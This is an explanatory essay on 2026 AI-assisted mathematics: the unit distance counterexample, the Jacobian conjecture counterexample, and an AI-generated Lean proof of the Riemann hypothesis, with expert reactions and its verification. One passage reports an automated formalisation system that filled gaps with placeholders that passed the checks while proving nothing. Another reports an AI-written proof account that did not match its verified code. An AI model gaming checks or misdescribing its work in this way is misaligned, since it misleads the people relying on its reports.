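The AI proof was also harder than it had to be. It used many different primes, each to the first power, so it had to balance the number of primes that split against how thinly the field's numbers spread out. After reading it, Sawin realised that high powers of a single prime would do. Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle", since a known theorem supplies as many splitting primes as needed. They had found these improvements by the day of the announcement, so they clearly understood the proof.

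### Nine verdicts

Each of the nine also wrote a personal reflection.

| Mathematician | Earlier contact with the problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Had heard Erdős lecture on it | Outstanding, since many excellent researchers had failed |
| Thomas Bloom | Runs a website of Erdős's problems | Surprising, but in hindsight a natural extension of Erdős's grid |
| Timothy Gowers | Had thought about it a little | Good enough for a top journal, but perhaps only a few hints away |
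| Daniel Litt | Knew the statement | Clever and natural, and the first AI result to excite him in itself |
| Will Sawin | Doesn't say | The obvious first attempt gives no sign that this route works |
| Arul Shankar | None | A very "human" proof, though extremely ingenious |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly tried to disprove the conjecture | Intimidating, even for someone who knows how it goes |
| Victor Wang | Had heard lectures on it years earlier | Short enough to check fairly smoothly |
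| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | The same experts could have found it if they had looked |

Wood believes the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the AI's solution. But she adds that nobody had a reason to bring them together. Bloom similarly says that to find it, one person would have needed time for the problem, a serious wish to prove Erdős wrong, faith in other number fields, and enough knowledge of the theory behind the towers. He thinks the model succeeded by combining superhuman patience with wide technical knowledge.

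Tsimerman's view deserves particular weight because he had looked for a counterexample himself before anyone knew the answer. He used a varying family of number fields but kept their degree bounded. He considered letting the degree grow, but found the idea "very scary" and thought that it often fails. Sawin explains that a few trials would not have encouraged him, because in any single fixed field the natural calculation gives the same growth as Erdős's grid, so moving to a bigger field seems to gain nothing.

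Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening adjusting to the possibility that it would soon be "all over for mathematicians". The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, and felt relieved. A proof had seemed to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things and getting lucky.

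Gowers then tried to measure this difference. Suppose an expert needs *k* bits of hints to reconstruct a proof, plus time *t* to work out the rest. Without the hints, the expert could try all 2^*k* possible sequences of hints, so the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*. The first hint for this problem would be to look for a counterexample. That is formally a single bit, but Gowers counts it as more because hardly anyone expected one to exist. He guesses, in what he admits is wild speculation, that the complete list of hints is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related Erdős conjecture.

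The model's chain of thought, the text it generated while working, gives some support to Gowers's picture of trying lots of things. Shankar reports that the model spent most of it trying to build a counterexample, taking ideas from many areas and dropping them fairly quickly. One passage suggests that a very high degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". After reaching the crucial idea, the model developed it quite methodically, which looks less like luck.

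### Finding it again, and using it

In *Stellar Colosseum*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) gave the problem to a Google system after OpenAI's announcement. The system has many copies of a model propose strategies, look for flaws in them and combine what survives. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After 15 rounds of exploration, it had found the central structure of OpenAI's solution and written a 22-page draft.

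This is better evidence that the approach was within reach than anyone's feeling about it afterwards. But when the researchers chose the problem, they already knew that the conjecture was false and that an AI could refute it. One successful run also doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

People soon used related techniques on another of Erdős's conjectures, which concerns how many different sums and products can be made from two numbers in a set, including a number paired with itself. The set {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 different sums and 9 different products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums but only 7 products. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that for a large set of *n* numbers, at least one of the two counts must be close to *n*². According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), four mathematicians, including Bloom, found sets of real numbers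 for which both counts grow more slowly than that. Computational Complexity's *Would Erdos have been happy with the resolution* (2026) stresses that humans found this result. The conjecture for whole numbers is still open.

The method has limits, though. Sawin examined two problems closely related to the original and found serious obstacles in both. The first is to count how many different distances a set of points must have, and the second is to count unit distances in three dimensions.

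### The Jacobian conjecture

The second conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). A map's Jacobian determinant, which we calculate from its partial derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is invertible near that point, because it sends no two nearby points to the same place.

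In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must have a polynomial inverse. The example above has determinant 1, and its inverse is (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*). The restriction to polynomials matters. The exponential function *e*^*x* has a derivative that is never zero, but it has no inverse because it sends both 0 and 2π*i* to 1.

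On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X: "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false". Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post, which thanks Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, for asking about the problem, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. The counterexample sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the point with these coordinates:

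- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three points that all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), and we can check two of them by hand. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing *x* or *y* is zero, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2, so the three coordinates are

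−13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

−3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

A map that sends two points to the same place has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because we can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case remains open.

### Checked within a day

The mathematician John Baez (2026) explained on 20 July how to check the map by computer and said that a number of people had already done so. Others used a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Isabelle that checks proofs written in a formal language. The user enters the definitions, the theorem and the steps of the proof, and the program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022) reported that Lean had helped Peter Scholze, one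 of the world's leading mathematicians, verify a complicated proof of his own.

A proof assistant makes it very unlikely that a step is wrong, but it can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. A proof can also pass while relying on an unproved assumption. And a reader can know that a proof has passed without understanding it.

The Jacobian counterexample was easy to verify with proof assistants because checking it takes only algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) presents an Isabelle version dated 20 July and reports that a Lean version appeared the same day.

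The unit distance proof was much harder to formalise, so reading by experts was at first the better check. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes Lean, recalls in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* that he first asked whether anyone had formalised it. Nobody had, but he heard of a formal version within a week. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts. One automated system lacked the necessary number theory and filled the gap with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing. Another team finished, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems.

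### Why the Jacobian counterexample works

Two days after Alpöge's post, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Mathematicians use "digestion" to mean turning a first proof into one people understand. Tao wrote that the bare formula looks like a "massive miracle". For a map of degree seven in three variables, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant one (Tao's post gives 1,299), and all of them must be zero. Three polynomials of that degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

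The explanation begins with multiplying polynomials. Take a linear expression *L* = *as* + *bt* and a quadratic one *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², and multiply them to get a cubic. Most cubics arise in three ways, because any of their three linear factors could have been *L*. For instance,

*s*²*t* − *t*³/4 = *t* × (*s* − *t*/2) × (*s* + *t*/2)

Someone who knows only the product can't tell which factor was *L*, so multiplication is not invertible. But if we start from a known *L* and *Q* with no common factor and change the product very slightly, the factors also move only slightly, and we can still tell which is which. Multiplication is therefore invertible near such a pair but not overall, as a counterexample must be. The three points that Alpöge's map sends to (−1/4, 0, 0) correspond to the three ways of choosing *L* from this cubic.

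This map has too many variables, and it includes pairs that share a factor. Tao deals with both problems by imposing two conditions on the five coefficients:

*ad* + *bc* = 1

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1

The first fixes one coefficient of the cubic, and the second rules out a common factor. The remaining pairs form a three-dimensional space, which could easily be too curved for any polynomial change of coordinates to flatten. If *a* is not zero, we can choose *b* and *c* freely and solve for *d* and *e*. If *a* is zero, the equations become *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1, so *b* = *c* = 1, and we can choose *d* and *e* freely. Every value of *a* therefore gives a plane, and Tao found polynomial coordinates that join these planes into ordinary three-dimensional space. In those coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

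Litt gives essentially the same account in Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, where he describes a multiplication map with a few careful deletions that takes minutes to verify. Tao admitted that he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why the planes fit together so well. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (van Dobben de Bruyn, 2026) supplied one the following month, a general test for when such a space is flat. Van Dobben de Bruyn used no AI to find it, but he reports that Andy Jiang, who posted the first geometric explanation the day after Alpöge, had found that one with AI. So people followed this result quickly partly because they could ask AI about it.

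Mathematicians then built on the counterexample. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, constructed new examples in which a typical point can come from as many different points as you like. Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (2026) extends the result to a related conjecture. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the subject, published *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) in September. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, started from the formula and explained which combinations of *x*, *y* and *z* appear in it. They called explaining the coefficients an open problem, although Tao's derivation produces those too.

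People had already understood the AI's mathematical results by 21 July, when Fortune (2026) wrote that AI was "reaching places where the human mind can't follow".

### Known ideas, or hindsight?

Both results easily passed the tests of recognition and comprehension. The problems were famous, and people had failed to solve them for about 80 years, so nobody doubted that solving them was an achievement. Experts understood both solutions within days or weeks.

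Experts mostly failed to predict these results. On 16 April Bloom had put the unit distance problem on a list of Erdős's ten best, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month.

Most experts attributed the results to breadth, patience and a willingness to doubt what everyone believed. According to the MAA article, the unit distance model worked with known ideas, assumed Erdős was wrong and kept going. Litt thinks people believed the Jacobian conjecture mainly because nobody had refuted it, and so had little reason to try to refute it. As with AlphaGo's move 37, a program tried something people had learned to avoid. It is less clear how much credit the human partner deserves. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, cautioned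 that the Jacobian result had taken more than a one-line prompt.

People who say the ideas were already known are claiming both that the ingredients were in print and that a good mathematician could easily have put them together. The dates of the papers prove the first claim, but hindsight bias probably has a large effect on judgments of the second. Gowers's list of hints is open to this bias because he and Sawin drew it up after reading the solution. Tsimerman, who had tried the problem and failed before a solution existed, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

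The same caution applies to Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician quoted in The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, because he called the Jacobian counterexample just the sort of result to expect from AI only after it had appeared. But hindsight can't explain everything, since Google's system found the unit distance approach without looking it up, and the Jacobian construction needs little more than multiplying polynomials. Both solutions were probably much easier to find than 80 years of failure suggested, though harder than they looked a week after they appeared.

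Famous successes also make AI look more capable than it is. Wood points out that nobody sees all the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong. In May a Google DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried.

In August, after OpenAI announced ten more results, Gowers (2026) wrote in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that experts tend to be amazed at first, then look more closely and decide that the approach was not all that novel. He partly agreed. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he thought that models still lacked a "nose" for which approaches were worth pursuing. He said he would change his mind if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had considered trying.

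## The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The two famous AI results of the summer were both counterexamples. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had posted the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with Claude, and computers confirmed it within a day. At that point nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

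### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. Primes have no obvious pattern, but the formula li(*x*) gives a good estimate of how many there are below *x*.

| Below | Primes | li(*x*) | Error | √*x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78,498 | 78,628 | 130 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 50,847,534 | 50,849,235 | 1,701 | 31,623 |
| 1 trillion | 37,607,912,018 | 37,607,950,281 | 38,263 | 1,000,000 |

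If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √*x*.

Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 in terms of the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + …

*The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that this sum over all whole numbers equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann let *s* be a complex number and extended the function to values of *s* where the sum has no total. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. Each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x*, and if the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows roughly like *x*^β. The Riemann hypothesis says that every non-trivial zero has real part ½. A single zero with real part 0.6 would eventually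 produce errors on the scale of *x*^0.6, which is about 16 million when *x* is a trillion, compared with 1 million for *x*^½.

Yates (2026) reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Alpöge also proved the generalised version for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

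### Hardly anyone expected it

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s when asked in July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so the true expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was failing to treat the question as a sign that a proof might already exist.

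Tao's forecast was no more accurate. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao said on a podcast in October that the hypothesis was still beyond AI, and predicted that humans and AIs together might make further progress around 2050. In March, Tao had said that such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. Tao and the Metaculus forecasters all made their predictions before the announcement, so hindsight can't have influenced them.

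### Seventeen million lines, certified in a day

Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof as an archive of 175,187 Lean files, with about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. The files had almost no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

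The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Kevin Buzzard had proposed these checks for any proof of this kind eight days before the announcement.

1. The formal statement is the right one. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
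2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly altered one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Every step follows from the rules. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the hidden assumptions that had weakened some formal versions of the unit distance proof.

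Experts needed these programs even to recognise the achievement. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the argument in Alpöge's note made no sense to specialists. "It reads like it was written by an insane person," one said, adding that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Hardy could prove a few of Ramanujan's formulas himself and judge the rest by the formulas that accompanied them. But without a proof assistant, number theorists would probably have dismissed Alpöge's note as another of the false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that appear every year.

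The AI proof was correct, but people couldn't read it. On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a readable proof, a year earlier than planned. It was a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models had reported problems within about eight hours. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis, so the proof failed.

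### The argument in three steps

Bartosz Naskręcki, who had commented on the Jacobian result, built an illustrated atlas of the code called *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. It divides the argument into one hard estimate and two standard steps that derive the hypothesis from that estimate.

The estimate concerns sums over primes. For the zeta function, the sum is

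G(*y*) = Σ Λ(*n*)(*y*/*n* − 1) − *y* log *y* + (1 + γ)*y*

where *n* runs over the whole numbers up to *y*. Λ(*n*) is log *p* if *n* is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The sum at the front is a weighted count of primes and their powers, and the remaining terms subtract what we would expect on average. At *y* = 10 the weighted count is 9.11 and the expected part is 7.25, which leaves 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(*y*) always stays within about 0.046√*y* of log 2π, which is 1.84. At *y* = 10 that allows a difference of 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.02.

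1. **A ceiling.** The proof adds up sums like G, with positive weights, for a family of related functions. It shows that the total is at most *x*^(½ + 9ε) for every *x* between *Y* and *Y*^(3/2). Here ε can be as small as we like, and there are suitable values of *Y* as large as we like. If *Y* is 10,000, for example, the range runs to a million.
2. **No zeros to the right.** A zero with real part β greater than ½ would add a wave that grows like *x*^β. Because the weights are positive, the wave can't cancel out. Roughly speaking, a wave that goes down must also come up, and in a late enough range it would break through the ceiling. So there is no such zero.
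3. **No zeros to the left.** Non-trivial zeros come in pairs, *ρ* and 1 − *ρ*. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which step 2 excludes. Only ½ remains.

Number theorists know the methods of the second and third steps well, and Lean separately confirmed that these steps prove the hypothesis if the ceiling holds. So almost everything that is hard to understand is in the first step.

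### A chain of √X theta lifts

Alpöge singled out one of Claude's suggestions for that step. It comes from Sergei Stepanov's older method for proving a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite fields, which are number systems with a finite number *q* of elements. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. For instance, the polynomial (*x* − 2)³ is zero at 2 with multiplicity 3. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each of the *N* solutions is a zero of multiplicity *m*, then *N* ≤ *d*/*m*. If the degree is 1,000 and the multiplicity is 10, there are at most 100 solutions.

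This doesn't carry over to the primes in any obvious way, because mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, and whole numbers don't have derivatives. Claude proposed imitating multiplicity with theta lifts. A theta lift uses theta functions, the symmetric sums that Ramanujan's mock theta functions resemble, to turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a long chain would replace one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, so a sum over primes up to a million would need about a thousand.

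Alpöge wrote that this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and added, "And yet, what else could it be?" A square root is indeed the natural thing to try once someone has proposed a chain whose length depends on *X*, because Stepanov's multiplicity is about √*q* and the hypothesis is a statement about errors of size √*x*. But Fischhoff's readers also felt that whichever outcome they were told had been likely all along. Alpöge had thought about the problem since his student days without finding this idea, which is better evidence of how hard it was to find than how obvious it looked to him afterwards.

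### Twelve fields and no new kind of mathematics

As far as mathematicians could tell in the first weeks, the proof didn't need a new kind of mathematics. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. On the day of the announcement, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory and symmetry.

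The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this breadth with Claude's help. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics, then assigned each file of a Lean proof to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results in it. He calculated two figures. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 12 if the proof's steps are spread evenly over 12 fields and lower if most of the steps fall in just a few of them. The second is the share of cases where one step uses another in which the two steps belong to different fields.

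Zador compared Alpöge's proof with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and with human proofs of Fermat's last theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Alpöge's proof scored highest on both measures, with 12 fields and 29% cross-field links.

The ranking is plausible, but the numbers are rough. Zador says he isn't a mathematician and generated everything automatically, and he sorted two of the comparison proofs more crudely than the others. Such sorting can be unreliable. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the same code, the automatic classifier agreed with a language model's reading of a file only about half the time.

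Most of Alpöge's code builds tools that Mathlib lacked, while a proof in a better-covered area can import its tools. If Zador counted only the steps in each proof's own files, a proof would look broader simply because Mathlib had fewer of the tools it needed. Five proofs are also too few to show that AI proofs in general are broader than human ones.

Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, with a search that is wide as well as deep. His map can't confirm this, because it describes the finished proof and not how it was found. Alpöge's account doesn't sound much like brute force. He started from two ideas in a simplified problem and guided the work to a matching situation in the real one, and he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine notes that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. OpenAI had released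 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt each.

So most people who tried to explain the proof credited wide knowledge, technical fluency and an expert partner. These are ordinary advantages, though no human has ever had that much knowledge or fluency.

### "We don't even know why the theorem is true"

The evidence on comprehension suggests that the proof looks more like magic. No one had read all 17 million lines, and Maier wrote on 23 November that not even Alpöge could explain the whole argument. Alpöge admitted he had little mastery of some of the subjects it uses. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Yates compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37, but Fan Hui saw the point of that move in about ten seconds.

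The proof could have been incomprehensible because it was long, disorganized or conceptually difficult. Someone can shorten a long-winded proof or reorganize a disorganized one without having a new idea, but a conceptually difficult proof may stay hard even when it is short and well written.

A rewrite removed most of the code in five days, which shows that the first two causes mattered a great deal. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released two new editions. The table combines figures from Dehaye (2026), *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, and Jay (2026), *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

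| Version | Date | Total lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 November | 17.5 million |
| Original, trimmed by volunteers | 26 November | 13.7 million |
| Readable edition | 25 November | 478,000 (about 300,000 of code) |
| Compact edition | 25 November | 113,000 (about 76,000 of code) |

The compact edition proves the same five theorems. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it passed all his checks, including six separate checkers, on 26 November. Sernau put the reduction at roughly 200-fold, from about 15 million lines to 76,000. At one line a minute for eight hours every day, reading the original would take about 86 years, and reading the compact edition would take just over five months.

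One group of volunteers tried to shorten the original by deleting everything that the final theorem never used. This would have removed only about 8% of the code, and their reduced version never compiled. The theorem therefore used nearly all of the original, but in a very roundabout way. The unpublished prose version had the same fault. Alpöge looked at its first theorem and found an explanation that a number different from ½ is either greater or less than ½.

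Much of the length was also familiar mathematics. According to Jay, the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, and the rest built the tools for it. Many of those tools belong to established theories that Mathlib had never included. Specialists who already know these theories don't need to reread the foundations, so they would have less to learn than the number of lines suggests.

But a proof's line count is a poor guide to its ideas. The compact edition is a quarter as long as the readable one because its writers aimed for few lines, and it is presumably harder to follow. Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would correspond to under 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This assumes that a line of the rewrite holds no more mathematics than a line of the original, which is unlikely.

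### What is left after the tidying

Conceptual difficulty is harder to measure, but there are signs of it. After the rewrite, volunteers merged more than 2,000 further changes in about two days, which reduced the number of results that the final theorem depends on by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on his own shorter version, thinks the effort is stuck and that further progress will take a bigger mathematical step. The small reduction suggests that the easy ones have already been made, though two days is a short time to judge by.

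Attempts to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language have met the same central difficulty. Rubinstein produced a 265-page draft by 22 November, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, the counterpart of the ceiling in the atlas, and reduces that inequality to 13 simpler statements, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists two shorter accounts that followed. One is Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the rewritten proof, and the other is a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that identifies the steps it still assumes.

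Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the Cambridge number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Thorne works on the Langlands program, so he is one of the people best placed to understand the difficult step.

By then a company called Axiom had already extended the method to a further version of the hypothesis for whole families of number fields. It did so within ten days of the announcement, assuming three published theorems. Extending a method is normally good evidence that somebody understands it, but when AI does much of the work, people can extend a method without understanding it, much as Alpöge had proved the theorem before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

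### Is it a proof if nobody understands it?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians want more from a proof than a guarantee, and that a proof should be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass those ideas on. A proof also lets people believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check it for themselves.

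Alpöge's code partly meets that last requirement. Anyone with the right computer can run the checks, and the rewritten version takes an hour or two on a fairly ordinary machine. Relying on the checks means trusting software, but De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians already trust one another for results outside their expertise, and that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes. Masullo's 940 pages were meant to be intelligible and shareable but didn't prove the theorem.

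They are right that certification didn't convey any ideas. Someone who learns that six checkers accepted the proof knows that the hypothesis is true, but knows no more about primes than someone who had assumed it. The factual disagreement is over whether people will come to understand the proof. Whether to call the code a proof until then is mostly a question of how to define the word.

Tao expects that it will. He ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were, and put this one last. He thought digestion would take some time but would be easier with a human author to ask. That author, Alpöge, can only answer for the parts he understands, but Ramanujan's readers had no such help with the mock theta functions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, cited by Torres, expects distilling the ideas to take years. Alpöge predicted in his note that others would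 massively simplify the argument, probably at once, and within a week they had massively shortened it.

In a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, Tao had already argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting it. He said the most valuable part comes when a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". Zador, who comes from outside mathematics, similarly thinks we feel we understand something when we can compress it into a theory small enough to run in our heads. By that standard even the compact edition is far too big, but so is a proof of Fermat's last theorem written out in full. Specialists understand such proofs by remembering a few main ideas and knowing how to fill in the rest.

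If AI does most of the digesting, people may understand the wrong argument. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed", because AI dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. In a paper summarised by Torres, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof didn't match the Lean version that had passed the checks. AI also helped write Rubinstein's and Adriazola's accounts of the Riemann proof. A reader could follow the whole of such an account and still need someone to confirm, step by step, that it describes the same argument as the code.
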